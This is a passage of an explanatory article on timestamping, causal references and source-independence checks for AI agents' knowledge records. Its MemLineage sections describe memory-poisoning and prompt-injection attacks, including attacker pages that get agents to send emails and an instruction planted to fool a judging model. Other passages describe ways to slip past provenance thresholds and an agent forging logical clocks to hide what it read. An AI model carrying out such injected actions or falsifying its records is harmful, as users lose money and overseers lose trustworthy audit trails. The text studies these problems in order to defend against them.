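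Another technique shows that a minimum amount of time passed between entries, but not the date. *Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026), an Internet-Draft about documenting how people write, uses verifiable delay functions, which are calculations that extra computers cannot speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. If the recorder runs one between entries, a keeper cannot invent a year's record overnight. But the keeper can still put the wrong year on it, and a forger with a faster processor needs less time. The draft, which expired in August 2026, provides for optional RFC 3161 timestamps to supply actual dates.

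### Which of two entries came first

Suppose two laboratories each have a note describing the same method. The first laboratory's note, A, is stamped 09:00, and the second's, B, is stamped 11:00. These stamps don't show that A was written first, because the second laboratory may have written B at 08:00, or a month earlier, and stamped it late.

The order depends on what B contains:

| B contains | When the second laboratory wrote B | Was A first? |
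|---|---|---|
| Nothing datable | Some time before 11:00 | Unknown |
| A beacon value from 08:30 | Between 08:30 and 11:00 | Unknown |
| A beacon value from 10:00 | Between 10:00 and 11:00 | Yes |
| The digest of A | After A was complete, and before 11:00 | Yes |

If B contains A's digest, A must have come first, even if every clock is wrong, because nobody could have known the digest before A existed. *A Web of Blocks* (Sheff, Myers and colleagues, 2018) describes Charlotte, a system built on this rule, in which blocks of data have no order unless one refers to another by its hash. Charlotte's timestamps are also blocks, and they show that the blocks they refer to existed before a given time.

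The table gives only the order of the notes, and the second laboratory may have had the method for months before it wrote B at 10:30. That laboratory also has little reason to add a fresh beacon value, which would make its note look later. Recorders should therefore add these values automatically, before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

### A study with both bounds

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM...*, used both kinds of bound in a randomised experiment. Two OpenAI models turned descriptions of psychological theories into small programs. The descriptions were written as either connected prose or labelled instructions, to test whether the labelled format would make the two models' programs more similar. Sixteen random bits determined which samples got which format.

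Readers of such a study have to trust that the researcher did not choose the analysis to suit the assignment. Panossian sealed the study's plan and software with an RFC 3161 token and with OpenTimestamps, and committed in advance to draw the bits from one particular future value of the NIST beacon. The digest that supplied the bits covered both the seal and the beacon value. These are the times on 7 August 2026, in Coordinated Universal Time:

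| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:33:22 | Panossian stamps the seal |
| 19:28:00 | NIST releases the beacon value |
| 19:32:26 | The software assigns the formats |
| 19:54:23 | The models finish the last of 320 programs |

The seal on the plan was stamped almost two hours before the beacon issued the random value. The plan was therefore written before the assignment was made, and Panossian could not have fitted one to the other. Neither of the study's two hypotheses held up. Panossian had set 27 criteria in advance and tested each hypothesis against all of them in two separate analyses. Of the 108 checks, 89 failed.

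When Panossian checked the study's OpenTimestamps proofs, 71 of 76 had reached Bitcoin blocks. The other five had been made that same day, so the delay was normal. Of the 71, 36 were in three different blocks and 35 in two. The proofs were completed on copies, because completing a proof changes the file and the originals would no longer have matched their digests. Other recorders should keep the original proof and store the completed one beside it.

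Panossian acknowledges that a dishonest experimenter could have sent the models extra requests outside the study's software, and that the seals would not reveal this because the provider does not publicly sign its responses. Panossian had also sealed and abandoned the study three times before this attempt, once after the models had written all 320 programs but before any results were computed. The sealed records of those attempts are public, but Panossian acknowledges that experience from them could still have influenced the final design.

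### Stamping many predictions and revealing one

The fourth seal would have been just as valid if Panossian had not mentioned the first three attempts. A stamp on one document does not show how many others the same person stamped. Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in a chat. If that person foresaw the argument, they could have stamped two conflicting versions and now produce whichever one helps.

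With a Merkle tree, this trick takes almost no effort. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. A forecaster can put every set in one tree, timestamp the root, and reveal the correct set with a proof of twenty digests once the results are known. The proof's length would not arouse suspicion, because OpenTimestamps routinely combines one person's file with those of many strangers.

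Someone can timestamp every plausible answer and later reveal only the correct one, but only if they can list the answers in advance. A timestamp on the full Euler proof would be strong evidence that somebody had it by then, because nobody can write out every possible hundred-page proof. A timestamp on the sentence "The forced approach works" would be weak evidence, since its author might also have timestamped "The forced approach fails".

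The strength of a short claim as evidence depends on whether it comes from a record that the keeper named publicly beforehand. In a numbered chain, rival predictions have their own entries, which an auditor can find with access to the whole record but not with only one entry and its proof. A keeper might also run a second record in secret, so a record that nobody had heard of before the dispute deserves little weight.

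### When the authority is dishonest or loses its key

Unlike Haber and Stornetta's scheme, RFC 3161 does not require a time-stamping authority to link each token to the one before it. A dishonest authority can therefore sign a token today with last year's date, and no other client will have a token that contradicts it.

A thief who copies the authority's key can do the same. Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. A complete log of the tokens the authority issued might separate the genuine from the false. They also suggest getting a second token from a different authority, so that a forger would need both keys. The two authorities should have different owners.

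A time-stamping authority can invalidate its old tokens even if it closes in good order. When it retires a key, it revokes the certificate and should give the reason. Tokens from before the revocation then stay valid, but if the authority leaves the reason out, the standard treats every token signed with that key as invalid.

Combining a token with an OpenTimestamps proof, as Panossian did, protects against all three problems. Neither a stolen key nor a missing reason on a certificate affects Bitcoin. However, if the token fails, the keeper can prove the time only to within a few hours.

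### Ageing signatures and the factoring of RSA-896

Many authorities sign with RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA public key contains a number that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. According to Scientific American, RSA Security published a list of such numbers in 1991 as a challenge to codebreakers.

In September 2026, Eric Lu factored the RSA challenge number RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits (862 bits). Later that month, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Weis considers 1024-bit RSA keys vulnerable to attack by many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors.

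Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit key, the size of RSA-260, has 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 keys. The usual estimates are 80 bits for a 1024-bit RSA key and 112 for a 2048-bit key. Factoring a 1024-bit key should therefore take about 64 times as much work as factoring RSA-260, and a 2048-bit key about 270 billion times as much.

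What this means for an old token depends on the length of the authority's key:

| Authority's RSA key | Value of a token that nobody has restamped |
|---|---|
| Up to 896 bits | Very little, because others could have forged it |
| 1024 bits | Doubtful, because a well-equipped organisation could probably have forged it |
| 2048 bits or more | Still good against any known attack |

Keys of 1024 bits were common when RFC 3161 came out in 2001, so this problem affects the oldest tokens. The owner of a genuine token from 2003 can no longer show that it is genuine, because a forger could produce one just like it.

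The same applies to the certificates that authenticate timestamp authorities. Cosmic (2026), a software company's news round-up, reports that a researcher factored the RSA keys of a certificate authority from the 1990s. Someone with such a key could invent a timestamp authority, give it a certificate dated 1998 and use it to sign tokens with dates in that year.

Factoring an RSA key lets an attacker forge signatures, but it doesn't weaken hash chains, Merkle trees, printed roots or the hashes that link Bitcoin blocks, because these all depend on the hash function. Haber and Stornetta noted in 1991 that their linking fixes the order of documents even without signatures. A keeper with only RSA-signed timestamp tokens is therefore at greater risk than one who also used OpenTimestamps or a newspaper.

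Newer signature methods may not stay secure either. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reports that a Claude model recovered the full key in a weakened version of HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says this does not threaten any system in use.

### Renewing old stamps

A keeper can keep an old token trustworthy by having it stamped again before anyone can forge it. Suppose an authority signed a token in 2005 with a 1024-bit key, and the keeper had another authority stamp that token in 2015 with a 2048-bit key. Anyone who factors the old key in 2026 can forge tokens dated 2005, but cannot show that they existed in 2015. The second stamp shows that the keeper's token existed in 2015, when nobody is known to have been able to forge it, so its original date still stands.

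The keeper has to obtain a new stamp on a token before forging the token becomes feasible. A stamp obtained in 2026 on an unprotected 1024-bit token shows only that the token existed in 2026, when it could already have been a forgery.

If the hash function is the weak part, the keeper must use a newer function to hash the document and the old token together, then stamp the result. This settles which document the token belongs to. Stamping the old token alone is not enough, because it contains only the document's digest. If two documents share that digest, the token matches both, however often the keeper restamps it. Haber and Stornetta made this mistake in 1991, and Bayer and colleagues corrected it the following year.

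A hash chain can automate part of timestamp renewal. If the recorder adds each timestamp token it receives to the chain, every later head (the chain's latest hash) covers that token. Timestamping a later head with a stronger key, or through Bitcoin, then renews all the earlier tokens. The keeper has to handle only the newest tokens separately, when closing the record or changing timestamping authorities.

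Changing to a new hash function takes more work, because the recorder has to read and hash every stored item again, along with the old entries and tokens. It can put all the new hashes in one Merkle tree, so a single new stamp is enough. It cannot rehash items that the keeper has deleted, but their old digests no longer serve to prove any content anyway.

A year of hourly tokens takes up only about 41 megabytes, at the 4,633 bytes per token that Sahir measured. The keeper should also save the certificates and the lists of revoked certificates from each period. If the keeper has no authentic copies of those lists, Adams and colleagues recommend having a notary confirm the token instead of stamping it again.

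Certificates can expire sooner than expected. Panossian's checks relied on the certificate for the NIST beacon's signing key, and that certificate was valid only until 4 September 2026, four weeks after the experiment. A keeper should put these expiry dates in a calendar on the day the record begins, and renew well before them.

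## Recording what each item was derived from

Even exact timestamps don't show whether one item was derived from another. The purchasing assistant saved its summary a minute after it fetched the news page about Norbury Castings, but it might have based the summary on an email it read that morning. To link the summary to the page, the recorder adds a causal reference, which is the digest of the page's entry, to the summary's entry.

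### Why references cannot form a loop

Here is the assistant's record again, with the causal references that the earlier table left out:

| No. | Item | Own digest | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norbury's price list | a41c | Nothing in the record |
| 2 | Confirmation of the order | 7e09 | a41c |
| 3 | News page: Norbury has stopped trading | c3d8 | Nothing in the record |
| 4 | The assistant's summary of the page | 15bf | c3d8 |
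| 5 | Confirmation of the deposit | 92e6 | 7e09 |

The hash chain also links entry 5 to entry 4, but only because the recorder wrote one after the other. The causal reference in entry 5 is a stronger claim, that the deposit resulted from the order. Entries 1 and 3 have no causal references, so they are root sources.

The recorder can compute the digest of entry 3 only once it has every byte of that entry. If entry 4 contains the digest of entry 3, entry 3 cannot also contain the digest of entry 4, because the recorder would need each digest to finish the other entry. It could get round this only by guessing a digest in advance, which is not feasible with SHA-256. *Merkle-CRDTs: Merkle-DAGs meet CRDTs* (Sanjuán, Pöyhtäri and colleagues, 2020) explains that a graph of entries linked by digests can only grow from entries that refer to no others, and that it cannot contain a loop.

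A reference from one entry to another, or a path of several references, proves which entry came first, even if the two are on different machines with wrong clocks.

### How clock errors reverse cause and effect

Most software orders events by their timestamps. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how much clock error this method tolerates. They split the work of answering requests with a language model into five stages, each on its own machine with its own clock. Then they shifted only the timestamps of the stage that ran the model.

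The logs made sense with a shift of up to 3 milliseconds, but at 5 milliseconds they showed messages arriving before being sent. The answers were still correct and the system ran at nearly normal speed, so users would not have noticed the problem.

The limit is this low because timestamps reliably give the right order only if the clock error is smaller than the time between the two events, and a message needs only a few milliseconds to get from one machine to the next in the same rack. Real errors can be much larger. Before Sharma and colleagues turned off automatic synchronisation, some of their clocks were more than 600 milliseconds out. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors handle time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% of clocks were within ten seconds of a reference clock.

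Sharma and colleagues could spot the errors because they knew when each message was sent and when that same message arrived. If two agents had each read a web page without exchanging messages, the logs could have reversed the order of the two readings without showing anything impossible.

### Counters instead of clocks

Logical clocks avoid the problem by counting events instead of measuring time. In the simplest kind, which Leslie Lamport proposed in 1978, each agent keeps one number, adds 1 to it for every event, and attaches it to each message it sends. When an agent receives a message, it takes the higher of its own number and the message's, then adds 1.

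A vector clock has a separate number for each agent. An agent adds 1 only to its own number, and when it receives a message it first takes the higher value in every position. Here are both clocks for two agents, A and B, that exchange three messages:

| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| B fetches the news page | 1 | (0, 1) |
| A fetches the price list | 1 | (1, 0) |
| A sends message 1, a question about Norbury | 2 | (2, 0) |
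| B receives message 1 | 3 | (2, 2) |
| B sends message 2, which says Norbury has closed | 4 | (2, 3) |
| A receives message 2 | 5 | (3, 3) |
| A sends message 3, which proposes a new supplier | 6 | (4, 3) |
| B receives message 3 | 7 | (4, 4) |

An event that could have influenced another always has the lower Lamport number, but a lower number doesn't prove that influence was possible. For example, B's fetch of the news page has a lower number than A's first message, even though A had heard nothing from B when it sent that message.

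With vector clocks, one event could have influenced another only if none of its numbers is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. The clocks (0, 1) and (2, 0) are each higher in one position, so they correctly show that neither event could have influenced the other.

All of this assumes honest agents. Suppose A's operator wants to pass off the new supplier as A's own idea. A can label message 3 with the Lamport number 3, which is lower than message 2's number. With vector clocks, it can use (3, 0), which implies that A had heard nothing from B. B knows that it sent message 2, but the numbers don't prove that A had received it.

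### Chrono's verifiable clocks

*Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes Chrono, a system that attaches a proof to every vector clock. To advance its clock, an agent submits its current clock and the clocks of any messages it has received. Independent validators check the proofs on all these clocks, compute the new clock and sign it. Other agents ignore clocks without a valid proof.

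Having each agent sign its own number would not be enough. Sun and colleagues show that a dishonest agent could hide what it knew by building a clock entirely from genuine numbers, taking a new number from one message and an outdated number from another.

Chrono can also stop an agent from going back to an older clock. Once A has registered the arrival of message 2, its clock is (3, 3), and the validators have a record that A has reached 3. They will not advance A's old clock, (2, 0), so A cannot get a proof for (3, 0).

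A could get round this by not registering message 2 when it arrives. Chrono's rules let an agent advance its clock without including another agent's, which it has to do for events that involve no message. A could therefore read message 2, advance from (2, 0) to (3, 0) and get a valid proof. Sun and colleagues assume in their examples that the dishonest agent includes the message it has just received. The remedy is again a gateway that registers each message before A can read it.

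If up to two of five validators may be dishonest, three signatures are enough to show that a clock was calculated correctly, because at least one comes from an honest validator. Preventing a return to an older clock takes four signatures, because any two groups of four signers share at least one honest validator. Trusted hardware can replace the validators for checking the calculation, and both methods take milliseconds. A purely cryptographic proof needs no validators, but it takes more than a second and cannot prevent a return to an older clock.

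Causal references are simpler than vector clocks for most knowledge records. A vector clock for OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents would need 10,000 numbers, or 80 kilobytes per message at eight bytes each. (Chrono saves space by omitting agents that had no part in a clock's history.) A causal reference takes 32 bytes however many agents there are. Sanjuán and colleagues note, however, that the history grows with every event and that software has to search it to find out whether one entry came before another.

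As with Chrono, an agent can still leave a reference out.

### Weaving separate records together

Two organisations that do not trust each other can establish the order of their entries by storing each other's heads. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement*, developed the method for services such as time-stamping and certificate authorities. Suppose two laboratories use it every hour:

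1. The first laboratory sends the second its latest signed head, with proof that it extends the last head it sent.
2. The second laboratory checks the proof and enters the head in its own record.
3. It replies with a receipt, which contains its own next head and proof that this head covers the one it received.
4. The first laboratory checks the receipt and stores it.

The second laboratory sends its heads to the first in the same way. Suppose the second laboratory writes a note about a new method between the exchanges at 10:00 and 11:00. The note must be later than the first laboratory's 10:00 head, because the chain leading up to the note contains that head. It must be earlier than the first laboratory's next head after the 11:00 exchange, because that head covers the second laboratory's 11:00 head, which covers the note. The first laboratory can therefore place the note within about an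 hour on its own timeline without trusting the second laboratory's clock.

Since each laboratory has the other's head, neither can now insert an entry from before 10:00. If one laboratory closes, anyone who has the note and its proofs can still prove the order. More frequent exchanges give a more precise order but take more computing. In Maniatis and Baker's prototype, groups of up to several hundred services needed roughly 2 to 8% of the processing power of a PC-class server from the early 2000s.

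A dishonest laboratory could still fork its record and show each branch to a different partner, as Maniatis and Baker acknowledge. Forking cannot reverse an order already proved, but a partner who has only one branch cannot date entries that appear only in the other.

### What could have influenced an item, and what did

All these methods establish what an agent could have known when it wrote something, but not what it used. *CHRONO* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of that system, gives a simple example. Computer B receives data from computer A, ignores it, and makes a new version of the data it started with. B's vector clock now implies that the new version may depend on A's data, although it does not.

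Hu and colleagues therefore track data instead of events. Each new piece of data gets a clock that reflects only the pieces the software used to make it. This works well if a program has definite inputs, such as two columns of figures that it adds.

A language model's input is its whole context window, which may contain hundreds of pages, but a sentence it writes may depend on one line of that text or on none of it. So the recorder has to choose which items to list as the sentence's parents.

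Suppose that on 15 March the assistant writes itself a note to pay Norbury's deposit. Its context window contains the order confirmation, the summary of the news page and ten unrelated emails. Four methods of choosing parents would treat the note differently:

| Method | Likely parents of the note | What it over-records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List everything in the context | All 12 items | The ten emails | What the model learned in training, and anything the recorder did not see |
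| Ask the model to name its sources | The order confirmation | Sources the model names but did not use | Sources it used but does not name |
| Have a second model score each item's influence | The order confirmation | Items that merely resemble the note | Influence that does not show in the wording |
| Measure the model's attention to each item | Hard to predict | Items the model processed heavily but did not follow | Influence that arrives through other parts of the text |

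Listing everything is the safest method, but it soon connects almost everything to everything else. If each item has 20 parents, a note can have up to 8,000 ancestors three steps back.

Ouyang and Hou, who developed MemLineage, found that such broad links can block legitimate tasks. In 13 scripted cases, an agent had a legitimate task, such as paying a bill, but its context also contained an attacker's text. A rule that blocked sensitive actions whenever the context included anything untrusted prevented all 13 tasks. Another rule traced where each detail of the action came from, such as the recipient of a payment. It rejected the attacker's details in all 13 cases, and nine of the tasks were still completed, some with details substituted from a trusted source. The recorder should therefore give each detail of an important action its own references.

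Prompting the model to list the sources of each item takes little work, but the list is unverified. MemLineage can work this way, though by default it treats the items the agent last retrieved as candidate parents of a new item.

A second model can narrow the list, but this requires an extra call each time the agent saves something. It also gives attackers another target, because a web page could contain an instruction to score that page as unimportant. MemLineage passes each item to the judging model as quoted data and tells it not to follow instructions in the data. Ouyang and Hou say that this reduces the risk but does not remove it. To limit what an attacker can do, MemLineage also considers at most 20 items and cuts each to 2,000 characters, so the judging model would not see a decisive sentence on the third page of a document.

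Attention weights are numbers inside the model that determine how much each part of the text contributes to the processing of another part. Ouyang and Hou propose adding them up for each source, but they have not yet measured how well this works. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not give. A high total also does not prove that the model would have written something different without that source.

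He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose a memory system for groups of agents that links each belief to a "justification set", the evidence and earlier beliefs that the system judges to have been causally relevant. He and Yu count these links among the parts of the system that users have to trust. Secure storage can show that nobody changed a link, but not that the link was correct when it was recorded.

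A recorder should list everything in the context as a possible parent, because an auditor can disregard irrelevant links but has no way to restore any the recorder left out. It should store any estimate of influence separately, labelled with the method that produced it.

### How MemLineage passes on an untrusted origin

MemLineage works out an item's trust level from the levels and estimated weights of its parents. There are four levels:

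- 0: trusted, such as a user's own instruction
- 1: derived from trusted items
- 2: derived from untrusted items
- 3: external, such as a web page

A new item *c* gets the highest, and so least trusted, level among the parents *p* whose weight *w* is above a threshold τ:

```
trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ
```

Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the assistant writes its summary from the news page (level 3, weight 0.9), a user's instruction (level 0, weight 0.6) and an advertisement (level 3, weight 0.1). The software ignores the advertisement and gives the summary level 3 because of the news page. If the assistant later writes a note based on the summary, the note also gets level 3 if that link's weight is above 0.3. An untrusted origin carries through any number of steps, as long as every link's weight is above the threshold. Before a sensitive action, such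 as sending money, MemLineage checks the levels of the memories the action is based on and can refuse it.

If no parent is above the threshold, the item gets level 0, so a memory whose origin the software failed to find counts as fully trusted.

Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker plants memories that take effect when a query contains certain words. In the second, the attacker gets false "experiences" into memory through a channel that the agent uses legitimately, so they carry the agent's own signature. In the third, the attacker only writes a web page or document. The agent summarises it, signs the summary and acts on it in a later session. The table shows which attacks succeeded:

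| Defence | Planted memories | False experiences | Summarised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Signatures and a Merkle log, without derivation links | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Signatures stopped the planted memories because the attacker had no registered key. They failed against the other two attacks because the agent's signature was genuine, and a signature only shows who wrote a memory, not what the writer had been reading.

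The tests of MemLineage used scripted attacks and scripted agent responses. They show that its rules work as designed, but not how often it would stop a real attacker. The test harness also gave every parent a weight of 1, so the results support listing everything in the context as a parent, but not estimating how much influence each parent had.

Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with real models, in which the agent summarised an attacker's document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and gpt-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model ever did. A third model, gpt-5.2, never carried out the action even without a defence. The results are encouraging, but with only 20 trials, the true failure rate for gpt-5.3-codex with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

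### Why longer derivations need a lower threshold

Estimated weights create a problem when an agent summarises a page, then summarises the summary, and so on. A judging model may become less sure at each step that the new text depends on the previous one. Ouyang and Hou simulated this with a first link of weight 0.9 and a 30% drop at every later step, so the weight of link *K* is:

```
w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)
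```

The weakest link is the last one, and it determines whether the untrusted label reaches the final item:

| Steps from the web page | Weight of the last link | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Label kept | Label kept | Label kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | Label kept | Label kept | Label kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | Label kept | Label kept | Label lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | Label kept | Label lost | Label lost |

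A threshold of 0.5 is safe for a summary of a summary but fails one step later, and the resulting note counts as fully trusted. After five steps, the threshold has to be below about 0.216. Raising the threshold makes the system more lenient because the system then ignores more parents. The 30% drop is an assumption, so a builder should measure how a real judging model behaves before choosing a threshold.

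An attacker can exploit the threshold without a long derivation. With a threshold of 0.3, one of Ouyang and Hou's attacks succeeded when they reduced the untrusted parent's weight to 0.2 and kept the trusted parents' weights high. Another succeeded when they had the agent save a memory with no declared parents and no recent retrieval.

MemLineage's stricter settings blocked both attacks. One counts every link with a weight above zero, and another blocks sensitive actions based on memories without parents. The second setting also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which a user had directly saved an instruction to send an email.

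When an item in a knowledge record lists no parents, the entry should show whether the item came from outside or the recorder could not find its parents. Otherwise a note whose sources went missing will look like a root source. The record's keeper might also leave references out on purpose.

### Summaries of many memories

Agents regularly condense old memories to save space, and sources are most easily lost at this step. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that condensing can delete the exact name or date that a later action needs, though the summary may still do well in tests of overall recall. They list preserving an item's origin among five properties that such systems should maintain throughout.

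Ouyang and Hou ran a scripted test in which an agent summarised a supplier's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. A system that used signatures but did not record what each item was derived from treated the summary as a trusted memory with no parent items, and the agent sent the attacker's email. MemLineage had kept the link from the summary to the document, so it blocked the email.

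Suppose the purchasing assistant condenses 50 notes about Norbury into a one-page profile and deletes the notes. If the profile's entry refers to all 50, an auditor can trace the profile to them even if only their digests remain. The references take up 1,600 bytes. If that is too much, the recorder can put them in a Merkle tree, enter only the 32-byte root and store the list separately. Proving that a note was among the 50 then takes at most six digests.

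The recorder should not use estimated weights to shorten this list. MemLineage's judging model takes at most 20 candidates, so at least 30 of the notes would get no score. A judge might also give every note a weight below the threshold because none contributed much, and a profile made entirely from web pages would then count as trusted.

Complete references also help when a source turns out to be wrong. The company can follow them forwards from the news page to find every summary, profile and plan that may contain the page's wrong date for Norbury's closure. He and Yu similarly use their justification sets to repair or remove beliefs that depend on a false premise without discarding the rest of the agent's memory.

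Even a complete list does not show which of the 50 notes a sentence in the profile came from. If the profile is one entry, an auditor who doubts the closing date has to search all 50 notes. The assistant should therefore save each claim as a separate item with its own references, and the profile can refer to those claims. A ten-claim profile would need 11 entries instead of one, which adds only 5 to 20 kilobytes at the size Sharif estimates.

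## Checking whether sources are independent

Suppose a manager asks the purchasing assistant whether Norbury Castings is insolvent, and the assistant finds six notes in its memory that support this. Several of the notes may repeat one source. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the term "false corroboration" for the mistake of treating such notes as independent confirmations. If the notes have complete causal references, ordinary software can count the sources behind them.

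### Tracing notes back to their roots

The software looks up the entries a note refers to, then the entries those refer to, and so on until it reaches the root sources. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, define the roots of an item *x* recursively:

```
Roots(x) = {x}                                if x has no parents
Roots(x) = the roots of all of x's parents    otherwise
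```

The search always ends, because causal references cannot form a loop. Here is the result for the six notes, all of which the assistant wrote:

| Entry | Derived from | Root sources |
|---|---|---|
| Rating agency's report on Norbury | Nothing in the record | Itself |
| Payment data from Norbury's bank | Nothing in the record | Itself |
| Note 1: summary of the report | Rating report | Rating report |
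| Note 2: email that quotes the summary | Note 1 | Rating report |
| Note 3: risk score | Rating report | Rating report |
| Note 4: German translation of the email | Note 2 | Rating report |
| Note 5: list of missed payments | Bank data | Bank data |
| Note 6: supplier profile | Notes 3 and 5 | Rating report, bank data |

Under He and Yu's test, two items are independent only if each has at least one root source and they have none in common:

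```
Independent(x, y):  Roots(x) and Roots(y) are both non-empty
                    and Roots(x) ∩ Roots(y) is empty
```

The six notes form 15 pairs, but only the four that match note 5 with one of notes 1 to 4 pass the independence check. Note 6 shares a root with every other note. No three notes are all independent of one another, so the six apparent confirmations count as only two.

Counting the roots also gives two here, but it can overcount. Suppose one note draws on the rating report and the bank data, a second on the bank data and a court filing, and a third on the court filing and the rating report. The three notes have three roots in total, but no two notes are independent because each pair shares one.

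The test requires non-empty sets because an empty set shares no members with any other set. Without this condition, a note whose sources the recorder failed to find would count as independent of every other note.

He and Yu's version still has a gap because it drops any root that the keeper's policy does not recognise before it compares the sets. Two notes that share an anonymous forum post will therefore pass as independent if each also has a recognised source of its own. A note with one known parent and one missing parent can pass too. It is safer to compare the complete sets and to treat any note with a missing parent as unproven.

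The software also has to follow the right links. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a way to repair an agent's memory after false information gets in. The method follows links that show support, citation or derivation. It ignores the link from a new version of an item to the version it replaces, because replacing a memory is not evidence for it. However, a plan that fixes a destination and a budget passes the method's check if it cites one sound source, even if that source covers only the destination. The supplier profile could have the same problem, because it might use the bank data only for Norbury's address. This is another reason to give each claim its own references.

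Finally, one document can enter the record twice. If the assistant fetches the rating report from two websites, the recorder creates two root entries. The software can merge them if the files are identical, because their content digests will match, but not if one website has added a banner. Near-copies are common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English articles to a near-copy from another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared owners or syndication. A root source is where the system's own record of an item begins, which may be several steps after the information first appeared.

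Two items can fail the test even if neither came from the other. OpenAI's proof and the one by Buckmaster and Alpöge would fail it simply because both draw on the earlier work from Madrid.

### Why comparing the texts is not enough

Comparing the wording of the notes might seem an easier way to find repeats. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no such method can always work. (In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many.)

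Suppose Norbury is as likely to be insolvent as not. Two reports, each with a 70% chance of being right, both conclude that it is insolvent. If one is a copy of the other, it adds nothing, and the probability of insolvency is 0.70. If the reports make their errors independently, the probability is higher:

```
0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845
```

The two reports can be identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is about 0.772, halfway between the two correct values and off by 0.072 in either case.

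The error grows with the number of reports. If the rating report and the bank data are each right 70% of the time, and the six notes only repeat them, the probability of insolvency is 0.845. Treating the six notes as independent gives 0.994.

Similar wording can still be a useful hint that estimates share a source, but it can mislead badly. In 200 invented cases, Bara had an AI agent produce four estimates of a company's revenue, either all from one document or each from a different one. Software attached an explanation to each estimate, in similar or different wording, and grouped the estimates by how similar their explanations were. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one document to four changed it by only 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wherever Bara set the cut-off for similarity, the software either merged at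 least 84.6% of the pairs from different documents or split at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same one. The explanations came from fixed templates unrelated to the documents, so the test shows that the method can fail badly but doesn't measure how often it does.

Metales and colleagues used real news articles to test their detector, which looks for shared five-word phrases. It recognised 92% of reprints that they had trimmed as newspapers trim agency stories, but none of the versions that three language models produced by rewording the same 200 articles. Another test, which checks how many of the names in a later article are missing from the earlier one, was very good at telling the models' rewrites from independent reports of the same event, but it recognised only 17% of real articles that drew on a shared source. A close match in wording is therefore a good reason to merge two roots,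 but a poor match is no reason to call them independent.

### What repeated reports from one source are worth

Several agents reading the same document may make different mistakes. Combining their reports cancels some of those mistakes, but not the errors in the document itself.

Suppose *m* agents each estimate Norbury's debts, and each estimate has an error with variance *v* (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average). A fraction ρ of this variance comes from errors that all the agents share, and the rest is different for each agent. Averaging the estimates leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the rest by *m*:

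```
variance of the average = ρv + (1 − ρ)v/m
                        = v × [1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m
```

The average of *n* fully independent estimates would have a variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

```
n = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]
```

Every report counts in full if the agents share no errors (ρ = 0), and any number of reports counts as one if they share all their errors (ρ = 1). For values of ρ in between, the effective number of reports never exceeds 1/ρ. Bara, who traces the formula to survey sampling, shows that it is exact if the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports has the same correlation.

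To measure ρ, Bara had a small language model read short memos about the revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave three figures, and the model had to work out a total that the memo did not state. Counting only errors in the memos themselves as shared, ρ was 0.33. But repeated readings of one memo also tended to go wrong in the same way, with a correlation of 0.72 between their reading errors. Including those raises ρ to about 0.81, which makes a large difference:

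| Reports from one memo | Effective number, ρ = 0.33 | Effective number, ρ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The measured errors fit the higher value. The average of 32 reports had a variance only 18% lower than that of a single report, the same reduction that 1.2 independent reports would give.

Bara's experiments took more than 20,000 model calls. In the main one, software combined the reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the software treated all reports as independent, the interval did so 94.0% of the time with one report but only 26.3% with 32 reports from the same memo, because the intervals narrowed while the estimates hardly improved. Correcting for the shared memo kept the rate at 85.0% or above, and also correcting for shared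 reading errors kept it between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara added the second correction after seeing that the first was not enough, but estimated it from separate data.

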